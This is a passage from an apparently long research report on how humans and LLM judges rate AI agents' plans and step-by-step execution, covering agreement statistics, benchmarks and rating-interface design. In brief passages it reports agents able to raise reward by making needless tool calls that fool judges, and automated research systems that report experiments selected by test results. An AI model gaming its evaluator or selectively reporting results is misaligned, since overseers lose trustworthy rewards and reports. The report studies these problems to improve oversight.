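| Llama 3.2 8B (LLM judge) | 55.1% | 36.2% | 49.5% | 50.7% |

GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but did no better than guessing on hard multi-turn planning, though there were only 73 such pairs. Many judges missed that the user had changed the request partway through and preferred the agent that had completed the old plan. Some also preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls. An agent trained on such judgements could raise its reward by running searches it didn't need.

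Evaluators found long trajectories the hardest to judge. Their accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens, but several did worse than chance above 32,000. The trajectory of a research agent that reads dozens of papers can easily exceed that length.

Even so, a mediocre evaluator can help choose among finished runs. Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each task in a separate tool-use benchmark four times. Picking an attempt at random scored 49.3, letting Qwen-Plus pick scored 55.1, and always picking the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus's picks achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice. Using such an evaluator for reinforcement learning is harder, because the agent can learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

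The planning rubric behind these labels also covers execution. It gives the lowest score to any agent that falsely claims a tool returned a fact. Inventing a result is an execution fault, so a reward model trained on these pairs would learn a mix of planning and execution quality.

### Does the agent do what the plan tells it?

Training an agent to write better plans helps only if the plans affect what it does. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows that removing the plan to see whether the agent behaves differently can be a misleading way to test this.

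One experiment used simulated customer-service and office tasks, at points where the agent could usefully look up two pieces of information, A and B, in either order. The plans came in pairs that differed only in a phrase specifying which to look up first. In the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan, and 0.3% with the B-first plan.

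Removing the A-first plan therefore changed the agent's choice by only 6 percentage points, which makes it seem as if the agent mostly ignored its plan. But switching to the B-first plan changed it by 91 points. If $p_A$ is the probability of looking up A first, the two effects are related by

$$\underbrace{p_A(\text{A plan}) - p_A(\text{B plan})}_{\text{switching: } 90.6} = \underbrace{p_A(\text{A plan}) - p_A(\text{no plan})}_{\text{removal: } 6.0} + \underbrace{p_A(\text{no plan}) - p_A(\text{B plan})}_{84.6}$$

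The removal effect is small when the plan specifies what the agent would have done anyway. Li and colleagues use the term "default trap" for the mistake of concluding from such a small effect that the agent doesn't respond to plans.

The default can depend on something as trivial as the order of a list. In another set of retail tasks, A was the first record in a list of the customer's orders, and Luna without a plan looked it up first 96.7% of the time. When the team reversed the list, this fell to zero. The effect of removing the A-first plan rose from 3 points to 100, although the plan, the records and the agent were the same. The effect of switching plans was 100 points with either order.

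Both tests help decide whether to collect feedback on plans. Suppose the migraine agent searches journals first by default. Removing a journals-first plan would change almost nothing, so a rater's approval of that plan adds little. But replacing it with a registers-first plan could change the whole search, so it may be very useful for a rater to correct the plan.

Following one priority is also much easier than following a whole plan. These measurements stopped at the first relevant lookup, and in the retail and airline tasks one sentence naming the priority was enough to steer the agent. Oota and colleagues found that in most runs, agents did not complete all the steps they had declared. An agent might therefore obey "search the registers first" and still skip the fifth step of its plan.

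Obeying the plan also didn't reliably lead to success. In 1,080 complete runs, supplying a plan changed success rates by between −19 and +8 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. On airline tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the stated priority every time, but it succeeded in 31% of runs with no plan, 31% with the A-first plan and 33% with the B-first plan. It also used about 50% more tokens when it had a plan. This is partly because Li and colleagues chose tasks where either order was acceptable. A research plan that adds a search of trial registers changes which evidence the agent sees, so it could matter much more.

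### Good plans and failed tasks

Sun and colleagues suggest using their Agent Planning Benchmark to separate planning failures from execution failures. An LLM judge scores each plan without running it. It decides whether the plan would work, grades how serious its faults are, and checks for six types of error: misunderstanding the goal, leaving out part of the task, breaking a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool and making up facts. If the score is low, the fault is probably in the plan. If the score is high but success on the task is low, the fault is probably in the execution.

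They also ran plans in two environments with automatic scoring. One was a set of 200 simulated customer-service tasks, where each model wrote a plan and carried it out. Gemini 3 Pro then criticised the original plan without giving away the solution, and the model revised the plan and ran the task again.

| Model | Plans judged correct, before → after revision | Average task reward, before → after |
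|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

After revision, 83.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans were correct, but its average reward was only 0.69. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the reward lost on tasks with correct plans must have been at least 0.145 when averaged over all tasks. Better plans alone can't recover that loss, so a developer should look at execution.

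Qwen also earned reward on tasks whose plans the judge had rejected. Before revision, the judge accepted only 32.5% of its plans, yet its average reward was 0.58, so at least 0.255 of that must have come from tasks with rejected plans. Either the agent repaired or ignored bad plans as it worked, or the judge rejected plans that were good enough. This helps explain why a gain of 30 to 40 points in plan correctness raised the reward by only 0.03 to 0.07.

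When plans score high but the agent rarely succeeds, the judge may have approved bad plans, or the agent may have abandoned good ones. To find out which, a developer could read some of the failed trajectories to see whether the agent followed its plans, or give the same plans to a stronger agent. If the stronger agent succeeds by following them, the plans were good enough and the first agent executed them badly.

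This comparison works best when a program can check the result, such as a change to an airline booking. For an open research question, someone first has to judge whether the report is right.

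## How reliably can people judge execution step by step?

An agent can carry out a good plan badly, so someone has to judge the execution. Raters agree fairly well when they label every step of a short run with a reference solution beside them, but much less when they search a long run for the one step that made it fail. Raters who agree can still be making the same mistake, but when two raters label the same step differently, either one of them is wrong or the question is unclear.

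### How much agreement is due to chance?

Suppose two raters label the same 100 steps from migraine runs. Each rater calls 80 steps correct and 20 incorrect, and their labels overlap as follows.

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 72 | 8 |
| Rater A: incorrect | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 72 + 12 = 84 steps. But if both had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed often. Both would say "correct" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of steps and "incorrect" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

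$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.50$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had called half of the steps correct, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. A rater who called every step correct without reading any of them would still agree with rater A on 80% of steps, but kappa would be 0. Most of an agent's steps are usually fine, so a careless rater can look reliable because of high agreement.

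### Labelling every step

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs of tool-using agents. In half of the runs the agent looked up facts to answer questions, and in the other half it called software functions or dealt with simulated customers. The runs averaged 8.5 steps. The raters had at least a first degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and had passed a test. Two of them independently gave each step one of three labels:

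- **Correct:** the step is right and moves the task forward.
- **Neutral:** the step is reasonable but changes little, such as opening a valid link to a page that is down.
- **Incorrect:** the step is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's result or repeating a failed action unchanged.

The neutral label gives raters somewhere to put a sensible search of a trial register that finds nothing.

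The two raters gave the same label to 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance.

In pilot studies, the raters were inconsistent on the web research and customer-service runs, so Fan and colleagues gave them official solutions and labels proposed by three language models. Raters who rely on the same suggestions will agree more often. To check this effect, a separate group relabelled 100 of the runs without the models' labels. Their labels matched the original ones on 84% of steps, which is a kappa of about 0.66 if chance agreement was still 53%. The comparison isn't exact, because the original raters had already settled their disagreements by discussion. The original raters don't seem to have simply copied the models, since their final labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time.

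The labelling rules also affect the figure. Once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it also counts as incorrect until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated, so one judgement can decide many labels. If rater A thinks a ten-step run first goes wrong at step 3, rater B thinks step 4, and everything afterwards depends on the error, nine of their ten labels match and kappa is 0.74, although they disagree about where the run went wrong. The rule can also lower agreement, because two raters who disagree about whether the agent recovered will disagree about all the steps that follow.

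### Finding the step that caused the failure

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, gave raters the harder task of finding, in each failed run, the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. The 22 raters were computer science graduate students. The runs covered software repair, travel planning and web tasks, and had a median length of 145 steps. For 294 of the runs, two or three raters each submitted an answer, which gives 310 pairs of answers to compare.

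| Distance between the two raters' chosen steps | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps apart | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps apart | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% |

Near misses explain little of the disagreement. Of the pairs that chose different steps, only 17% were within five steps of each other.

Several agents with different roles shared the work in these runs. For example, one planned while others acted or checked the result. Raters also named the role at fault, and 66.1% of pairs chose the same one. These pairs picked the same step 59.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% for pairs that blamed different roles. Under the rating rules, if one agent faithfully follows another's faulty instruction, the error lies in the instruction. This is the boundary between plan and execution from the first section, so some pairs probably disagreed about whether the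 plan or the execution had failed.

One of the travel runs shows how an error can spread. The user wanted a three-day trip for one person on a budget of $1,200. At step 72, a search returned accommodation prices without labelling them as per night. In steps 73 to 77, the accommodation agent recorded five places as if the prices covered both nights. At step 83 it recommended the $317 place it had recorded at step 74, and at step 86 the planner built a budget on that price. A checking agent approved the total, and a manager corrected an unrelated sum without noticing the problem. Two nights actually cost $634, which with $596 for flights comes to $1,230 before food.

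The benchmark gives step 73 as the answer because the misreading first appears there. A careful rater could still choose step 74, where the agent misread the price that ended up in the plan. The automatic evaluator had failed this run for other reasons and never tested the budget, so a rater who started from its verdict might look for the source of a different fault.

### Why are the two results so different?

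Raters choose among three labels in AgentProcessBench and among about 145 steps in LongRCA Bench, where two people picking steps at random would agree 0.7% of the time. Correcting for chance therefore barely changes LongRCA Bench's 40.3% agreement, giving a kappa of about 0.40, but it lowers AgentProcessBench's 89.1% to 0.77. Real raters favour some steps over others, so chance agreement in LongRCA Bench is probably higher than 0.7% and its kappa somewhat lower than 0.40. The corrected figures are closer together, but the gap is still large.

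Raters who agree on most steps can still often disagree about whole runs. If two raters agree on 89.1% of steps and their disagreements fall at random, they will label every step of an eight-step run identically only 0.891⁸ ≈ 40% of the time. In practice disagreements probably cluster, which would make identically labelled runs more common. Language models show a similar gap as raters. The best one that Fan and colleagues tested matched people's labels on 81.6% of steps, but correctly identified the first error, or its absence, in only 65.8% of runs.

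Judging whether an error was decisive is also inherently harder than judging whether it occurred. A rater can check whether the agent misread a table by comparing the agent's note with the table. The rater then has to work out whether the misreading affected the result and whether the agent corrected it, perhaps a hundred steps later.

Length must make judging steps harder, but neither team varied length while keeping everything else the same, so nobody knows how much of the gap length explains. Practice may help. On an initial set of 100 runs, Zhang and colleagues' raters chose the same step in only 24.7% of pairs. The raters then refined how they searched the record and noted evidence, without changing the definition of an error. Any later improvement in agreement may also be partly because the later runs were easier.

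The 40.3% agreement rate gives a rough estimate of how often a single label is right. The estimate assumes that every run has one right answer, that raters work independently, and that two wrong answers never coincide. Two raters then agree only when both are right, so each must be right about 63% of the time (0.63² ≈ 0.40). With three raters, at least two would find the right step in about 70% of runs. Using three raters instead of one would therefore add only 7 percentage points, although runs on which all three disagree could be flagged as hard cases.

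Labels this noisy can still be good enough to compare systems. Zhang and colleagues tested six automatic methods for finding the faulty step. For the runs with several raters, they picked one rater's answer at random and scored the methods against it. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the same method came first every time. Errors in individual labels largely average out in a comparison like this, but not when a developer uses a single label to decide which step of a run to penalise.

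A real research run resembles LongRCA Bench more than AgentProcessBench. An agent that reads dozens of migraine trials leaves a long record, and the rater has no official solution to compare it with.

### Good work or a good result?

Raters can also give a single verdict on the execution of a whole run. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected separate verdicts on process and outcome for 106 runs of an agent that operates a web browser. The process verdict covers how well the agent worked given the conditions it met, and the outcome verdict covers whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login page it can't pass gets full marks for process but fails on outcome.

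Two outside annotators judged each run, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.57 on outcome and 0.45 on process. They also scored each run against a rubric. When the team converted those scores into process verdicts, counting 0.8 or more out of 1 as a success, kappa was only 0.36. Part of that drop comes from the cut-off, since scores of 0.75 and 0.85 are close but give opposite verdicts. The annotators' scores differed by 0.21 on average.

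The same work reports a separate pair of figures, 0.58 on outcome and 0.43 on process, for how well the team's automatic verifier agreed with the annotators' combined labels. This is about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but agreement doesn't show that either the verifier or the annotators were right.

Process agreement here is also well below the 0.767 in AgentProcessBench. The annotators had to give one verdict on a whole run, and for this first judgement they had a list of criteria but no reference solution. If the agent searched well and then misread one page, they had to decide how much the mistake should count, which they wouldn't have to do if they labelled each step separately.

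Agreement can't reveal mistakes that both annotators make. Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the verifier's verdict and reasoning after they had given their own verdicts. The annotators then changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. One said they had given too much credit to work that looked methodical. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. Some changed verdicts may reflect deference to the verifier, but in this case a person had missed a plain execution fault.

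The second round also shows that kappa can fall even when raters disagree less often. The number of runs with disputed outcomes fell from 22 to 18, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53, probably because more of the verdicts were failures. When most labels are the same, raters agree more often by chance, and the published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 52% to 64%.

People's judgments also depend on the instructions they follow. An expert on the team rechecked 30 runs that annotators for another benchmark had labelled successful, and judged 8 to be failures under the team's own guidelines.

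### Right answers from faulty runs

The strongest evidence about research agents comes from Wang, Feng and colleagues' *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). They ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 questions with known answers, which gave 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into spans, or stretches of work with a single local aim, such as checking a source. Two language models proposed which spans contained errors and gave reasons. Two experts from a group of seven then read the whole trajectory and accepted, changed or added labels.

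A span counted as an error only if the agent introduced or relied on a wrong or unsupported judgement that affected its route to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent recovered from didn't count.

By this standard, 97.3% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer contained an error, but so did 36.9% of the runs that ended in a right one. Across all runs the figure was 67.7%, which implies that slightly under half of the runs succeeded. In a typical 100 runs:

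| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one error span | 18 | 50 |
| No error span | 31 | 1 |

About a quarter of the faulty runs (18 of 68) still reached the right answer, and training on answers alone would reward those 18. Runs without errors almost always succeeded. But the experts could see the correct answer while they worked, so they may have looked harder for errors in the failed runs, which would exaggerate the difference between the two columns.

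Fan and colleagues found the same kind of mixture in shorter runs on web research tasks, where 12.4% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect. Judging an agent by its share of correct steps can also be misleading. The smallest model they tested succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

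Errors were much more common in some stages of a research run than in others. Wang and colleagues labelled 2.9% of retrieval spans as errors, compared with 60.5% of the spans in which the agent decided between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its final answer. Retrieval was by far the most common stage, so a rater who reads a trajectory from the top will spend most of the time where errors are rarest. A rater with little time would do better to start with the decisions and trace back the evidence for each.

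This pattern comes partly from how errors are defined, though. A claim becomes an error when the agent commits to it, and agents commit to claims mostly when they decide or write up. If the migraine agent never searches the trial registers, the error label might go on the later span where it concludes from journals alone that the drug works. The low error rate for retrieval therefore doesn't show that the searches were adequate.

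In one published case, the most visible mistake came well after its source. The question described a snooker match and specified, among other things, when the losing player had turned professional. In span 1, the agent settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship without checking it against the other conditions, and the experts marked this as the first error. In span 7, the agent used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy the condition about the loser. Most of the automatic auditors mainly caught this later, obvious contradiction. A hurried person could easily do the same, and a developer who acted on that label would correct the contradiction but not the agent's habit of committing too early.

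### What a rater can't see in the finished paper

All of these raters had the trajectory. Someone who has only the report is less able to judge the execution, as described in the first section. Luo and colleagues tested an LLM auditor on the work of two automated research systems. It did no better than chance from the papers alone, but with the logs and code its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of flawed cases that the auditor caught with the share of its flags that were correct.

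The logs helped most with faults in how the systems made choices. In one test, each system had to choose 4 of 20 datasets for evaluating its method, and tended to pick those with strong earlier results or the first few on the list. Someone reading only the paper would have no reason to suspect a problem with the four datasets. The systems also chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data, even when their results on the training or validation data were weak. A log can show the experiments that were left out. The code also helped reveal cases where the program didn't do what the paper described.

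The auditor was a language model, so these scores don't measure how well people would do. A human specialist might notice a suspiciously good result that the model accepted, or might tire of the logs before reaching the relevant line.

Specialists may also reject an agent's research even when it completes all the technical work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Working code is therefore weak evidence of sound research. Two cases can't show how common such rejections are, and authors may be hard to persuade when an agent's approach differs from theirs.

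### What a careful rating costs

Reading a trajectory takes a long time, even when a model has already marked the suspicious places. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists with more than ten years' experience checked errors that language models had flagged, deciding whether each error was real and whether the model had explained it correctly. They agreed well on this narrow task. On 15 trajectories that all three rated, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was about 0.78.

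| What the raters did | Time per trajectory |
|---|---|
| Checked flagged errors in customer-support runs | about 20 minutes |
| Checked flagged errors in data-science coding runs | about 30 minutes |
| Found the step that caused a failure (median 145 steps) | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Checked and completed error labels in research runs | at least 45 minutes in total |
| Annotated software-repair runs | about 2 hours |

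The figure of 30 to 40 minutes comes from Zhang and colleagues. The figure for research runs is calculated from Wang and colleagues' report that each of their seven experts worked for more than 300 hours, or more than 2,100 hours in total for 2,790 trajectories. Pisupati and colleagues cite the two-hour figure from earlier work. They add that an experienced engineer would need about one hour to do such a software task, so checking the agent's work can take longer than doing the task.

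Checking flagged errors takes less work partly because raters only remove the model's false alarms and don't search for errors it missed. Pisupati and colleagues knew about this limitation when they chose the method. It suits a developer who wants to know whether a judge's criticisms are sound, but it can't establish that a trajectory is free of errors.

If each rating takes 35 minutes, having two people rate 1,000 trajectories would take about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks for one person. That isn't clearly slower than carefully comparing finished work, since Goel and colleagues' experts took 45 minutes to compare two research plans. But many developers won't be able to afford two ratings of every trajectory. Pisupati and colleagues had all three raters label the first 15 trajectories and split the rest among them. Zhang and colleagues likewise had only one rater's answer for 747 of the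 1,041 trajectories in their main round, though they checked all the final labels again. Having several people rate the same sample is enough to estimate how reliable the labels are, but it doesn't correct labels that only one person gave.

Raters spend some of their time finding the right place in a long record. Zhang and colleagues gave their raters short factual summaries of what the agents had been doing, and a well-designed rating interface can reduce the search time further.

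## What should the rating interface show and ask?

The interface affects how long ratings take and what they mean, because raters can judge only what they see and choose only from the answers provided. In one trial, the research agent whose reports people liked best also had the lowest approval for its steps, perhaps because of how the screen described those steps.

### Two agents side by side

The trial took place on *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), a platform for comparing research agents. A person types in a question, and the platform sends it to two anonymous agents picked at random. Each agent's steps appear in its own column as it works, followed by its report. The person can vote any step up or down, highlight any passage of a report and vote on that, and choose the better report.

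Seventeen university students and industry researchers compared three agents on 176 questions. The agents were Perplexity's commercial product, the open-source GPT Researcher, and Simple DeepResearch, a basic agent the platform's developers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The participants cast 1,281 votes on steps and 593 on passages. A Bradley-Terry model turned the votes on reports into scores, with Simple DeepResearch's score fixed at 1,000.

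| Agent | Score for reports | Steps approved | Passages approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 1,135 | 74.7% | 88.5% |
| Perplexity | 1,087 | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Simple DeepResearch | 1,000 | 90.3% | 78.9% |

The table's passage approval rates are corrected figures, calculated from the vote counts published under the step heading, because the headings for steps and passages seem to be swapped. Under the passage heading, GPT Researcher has 445 upvotes and 151 downvotes, or 74.7% approval, which is its published rate for steps. The other two agents' counts under that heading also match their published step rates.

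The developers think GPT Researcher's step approval was low because it runs several agents in parallel and shows raters messages that are loosely ordered and often abstract. In a sample screen from the platform, one step reads only "Planning the research strategy and subtasks", so a rater can't judge from it whether the strategy was any good. Simple DeepResearch, by contrast, writes out its reasoning and plans in full.

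This explanation is plausible but untested, and GPT Researcher's steps may really have been worse. The developers could test it by showing some raters a run with brief messages and others the same run in full. The approval rates also depend on which steps raters chose to vote on, and they voted on an average of only 3.6 steps per run, with two runs per question.

The ranking of the reports is also uncertain. The platform follows the method of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. On that site's scale, GPT Researcher's 48-point lead over Perplexity corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. If the random assignment was even, each pair of agents was compared about 59 times, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

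Raters in the trial compared reports with only two buttons, one for each agent. On four questions that the developers gave to several people, the votes split evenly in 4 of the 12 comparisons, and nobody can tell whether those raters disagreed or saw no difference. The released version adds "Tie" and "Both are bad". "Both are bad" could matter a lot for hard questions. In the invented migraine figures from the first section, 58% of reports are bad, so both are bad in about a third of pairs (0.58 × 0.58 = 34%). With only two buttons, a rater would have to choose one of the bad reports.

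### Four other designs

Lightman and colleagues had raters label each line of mathematical solutions as positive, neutral or negative, and published the labels as the PRM800K dataset.

In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), raters work alongside an agent that answers questions using up to 11 tools, such as web search, a calculator and stock price lookup. The agent proposes which tools to use and in what order, and the rater corrects this plan. The agent then takes one step at a time. At each step, the rater marks the agent's thought, choice of tool and tool input, and rewrites any part that is wrong before the agent continues.

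In Counsel, Pisupati and colleagues put the trajectory and an LLM judge's criticisms on the left of the screen. A form on the right offers three verdicts on each flagged error: correct, real but badly explained, or a false alarm.

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that converts agent records from six formats into a nested list of steps and lets the rater write the questions and possible answers. The rater also decides which kinds of step each question covers, and can make a question depend on an earlier answer. For example, "what went wrong?" can appear only for steps the rater has marked as critical.

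| Design | What raters judge | Answers | What raters know about the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Research Comparator* | Steps, passages and pairs of reports | Up or down, and the better report | Both reports, once they are ready |
| Lightman and colleagues | Each line up to the first mistake | Positive, neutral, negative | The correct answer |
| Nath and colleagues | The plan, then three parts of each step | Correct, or incorrect with a rewrite | Nothing, as the agent hasn't finished |
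| Pisupati and colleagues | Errors flagged by an LLM judge | Three verdicts on the judge | The whole run |
| Huang and colleagues | The kinds of step the rater selects | Whatever the rater writes | The agent's final answer |

### How large should a step be?

If steps are too large, raters can miss a fault inside one. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a coordinating agent twice asked a worker agent for notable American character actors. It got Charlie Chaplin and then Marlon Brando, each after four rounds of searching. A better question produced the name Bill McCutcheon, and the coordinator asked a worker whether he was an actor. The worker replied "yes", although its reasoning described him as a software engineer. The final answer, Bill McCutcheon, was correct.

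A rater who judged only the final answer would approve the whole run. One who judged each worker's reply would notice the wasted searches but would probably approve the "yes". Only a rater who read the reasoning behind that reply could see the contradiction.

Labeling smaller parts of a step isn't always better for training, though. Nath and colleagues trained several reward models, some with one label per step and others with separate labels for the step's thought, tool and input. They also varied whether the reward model saw what the tool returned. Each reward model picked one of 30 attempts at each task, and the table shows how often its pick had the right answer.

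| | With the tool's result | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| One label per step | 60.3% | 55.4% |
| Separate labels for each part | 49.5% | 45.7% |

The labels in this test came from GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show how well people judge steps of different sizes. The outcome may also depend on the scoring rule, which gave each run the score of its highest-scoring step, usually a late one. When Nath and colleagues used the average, minimum or product of the step scores instead, the best reward model's accuracy fell from 60% to 26% or less. So the test may mostly measure how well each reward model recognised a good ending.

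For a research agent, a sensible unit to rate is one action together with its result, such as one register search and the list of trials it returned. The case for showing the result is strong, because a rater can't spot a misread table without seeing the table. The size of the unit is supported mainly by argument rather than evidence. A smaller unit triples the rater's work if every step has three parts, and a larger one, such as "review the evidence", leaves the rater unsure what a down vote refers to.

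### Which answers should raters have, and when should they stop?

Like AgentProcessBench, PRM800K has a neutral label as well as positive and negative ones. Lightman and colleagues' labelling instructions define a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but doesn't bring the solution closer. In their account of the method, a neutral step can also be subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion. The label let them decide later how to treat such steps, and counting them as positive worked best.

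In research, it seems better to have separate labels for sound steps that find nothing and steps that do harm. A register search with no results belongs in the first group, and a misleading summary of a trial, which can make the report wrong, belongs in the second. Raters also need a way to say that they can't tell, for example because the agent cites a paper they can't open. No study here compares different sets of labels, so this advice is based only on reasoning.

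Lightman and colleagues' raters stopped at the first negative step, which kept the work short and made it easier to compare step labels with labels for whole solutions. But in Huang and colleagues' example, the coordinator's opening question gets the first negative label. A rater who stopped there would miss the better question that rescued the run, as well as the worker's contradiction, so raters of research runs should continue after a mistake, at least when the agent changes course.

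The PRM800K procedure also checked the raters. Before the main phase, raters labelled 30 solutions in which researchers had already marked the mistakes, and only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. Lightman and colleagues then mixed 10 to 20 such problems into each round of work and removed raters whose label quality fell too far. A research team could do the same with agent runs in which it has planted errors, such as swapped columns in a results table.

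Interfaces also determine which runs raters see. In a simulation that used a model's labels in place of people's, Lightman and colleagues estimated that labeling mostly solutions that looked convincing but were wrong was about 2.6 times as efficient as labeling solutions chosen at random. They could find wrong solutions automatically by checking the answers, but for an open research question, someone would first have to establish that the report was wrong.

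### Should raters know how the run ended?

Hiding the later steps from raters would produce the foresight judgements that MONA needs, but the raters would not see whether a mistake mattered or whether the agent repaired it.

None of the five designs tests the effect of hiding the outcome. Lightman and colleagues gave raters the correct answer because it can help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld worked solutions to avoid steering them towards one method. Only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the correct answer, so a rater who compared the last line with the answer usually knew there was a mistake to find. Knowing this makes raters more likely to catch real errors, and perhaps more likely to mark a harmless line as a mistake.

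ToolComp comes closest to having raters judge a step without knowing what follows, since they rate each step before the agent takes the next one. But the raters had the same tools as the agent and could look ahead. In Counsel, the LLM judge saw the run only up to the step it was judging, while the raters saw the whole run. The judge might flag an agent for not checking a figure, and a rater who can see the check two steps later would reject the flag. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the judge and the raters.

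The interface can collect both kinds of judgement in order. The rater first judges a step with the later steps hidden, then sees the rest and answers a separate question about whether any mistake affected the report. The interface keeps both answers, so a disappointing result doesn't overwrite the first one. The argument for this design is good, but it still needs testing. Developers could show half the raters the full run and the other half one step at a time, then compare how often each group approves sensible searches that found nothing.

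### Marking faults or repairing them

A correction contains more information than a mark, because it shows what the agent should have done. Each correction in ToolComp pairs the agent's version with the human's. Nath and colleagues used these pairs to test 16 language models as judges, counting a tie as half right. On average, the models chose the human version 68% of the time for steps and 66% for plans. GPT-4 chose it 56% of the time for steps and 72% for plans, so a good judge of plans isn't necessarily a good judge of execution.

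Correcting a run as it happens also lets raters judge the later steps on their own merits. Without correction, an agent that misreads the first trial may build on that mistake for the rest of the run. But the result is then no longer the agent's work alone. If a rater adds a register search to the migraine plan, nobody finds out whether the agent would have added one itself after seeing a reference to an unpublished trial.

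Corrections can be tedious to collect. Lightman and colleagues tried them in the first phase of PRM800K, where raters judged several candidates for each next step and could write their own step if all were wrong. Some solutions kept adding reasonable remarks that made little progress, and others needed constant supervision. This phase produced only about 5% of the labels before the team switched to labelling finished solutions.

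Corrections can also be wrong. ToolComp's questions had answers that a program could check, and Nath and colleagues reviewed every example again with three trusted annotators. They also redid the examples where four strong models all disagreed with the stored answer. A research team usually can't check its corrections this way, and a rater's rewrite may just reflect the method they prefer.

None of the studies in this report measures whether an agent improves more from an hour of a rater's corrections than from an hour of marking. A reasonable compromise would be for the interface to ask raters to mark every step they see, but to correct a step only when they have found a serious fault and know how to fix it.

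### Suggestions from a model

An LLM judge can direct raters to likely errors in a long run, but how useful this is depends on the judge. Pisupati and colleagues used three judge settings, and their raters assessed 1,131 flags:

| Judge | Flags | Right place and reason | Right place, poor reason | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
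| GPT-OSS, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |

The judge with the fewest false alarms isn't necessarily the best choice. Choosing Qwen3 over GPT-OSS at high effort would spare raters 36 false alarms, but it would also lose 146 flags that pointed to real errors (216 compared with 362).

These figures leave out the errors the judges missed, but developers can estimate those by also having raters check some unflagged steps. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 steps and raters confirm that 80 are errors. The raters also check 90 of the 900 unflagged steps and find 3 errors, which suggests about 30 errors among all 900. The judge would then have caught 80 of about 110 errors, or roughly 73%.

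Raters may also accept a suggestion without checking it. Huang and colleagues have the model answer before the rater does. Their tool records whether each answer came from the person or the model, and a suggestion never replaces a person's decision. However, the record doesn't show whether a rater who agreed had read the step or just clicked through. Their evidence is that two models gave the same answer to 20 of 22 questions, which doesn't measure how people respond to suggestions. With so few questions, the models' true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 97%.

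The better evidence favours having the person give a verdict before seeing the verifier's. Rosset and colleagues could see how their verifier changed annotators' verdicts only because the annotators had already given their own. If the verifier had gone first, any errors the annotators picked up from it would have looked like agreement.

Suggestions save less time if raters have to answer before seeing them, because raters must then find the errors unaided. Developers could therefore ask raters to answer first on a sample of runs and show suggestions from the start on the rest. If raters approve many more steps when they first see that the model has approved them, the suggestions are influencing them.

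### Linking claims to the record

To check a claim in a report, a rater has to find the step that produced it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for computational research that makes this easier. Each time its main agent sends another agent a request, the system saves the request, the result and the state of the work. It also keeps every version of the code, labelled by request. An audit agent, a language model with read-only access to these files, can then trace a claim back to its source.

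To test this, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result or removing a caveat. They did this five times with different selections. GPT-5.6-Sol then tried to identify the altered claims. Its F1 score was 0.965 when it had the records and 0.268 when it had only the report.

The gap partly reflects how cautious the auditor was without the records. It could call a claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as catching an alteration. An auditor that called all 50 claims misrepresented would have scored 0.667, because it would have caught every alteration but been wrong in half of its flags. The score with the records is well above 0.667, so access to them clearly helped.

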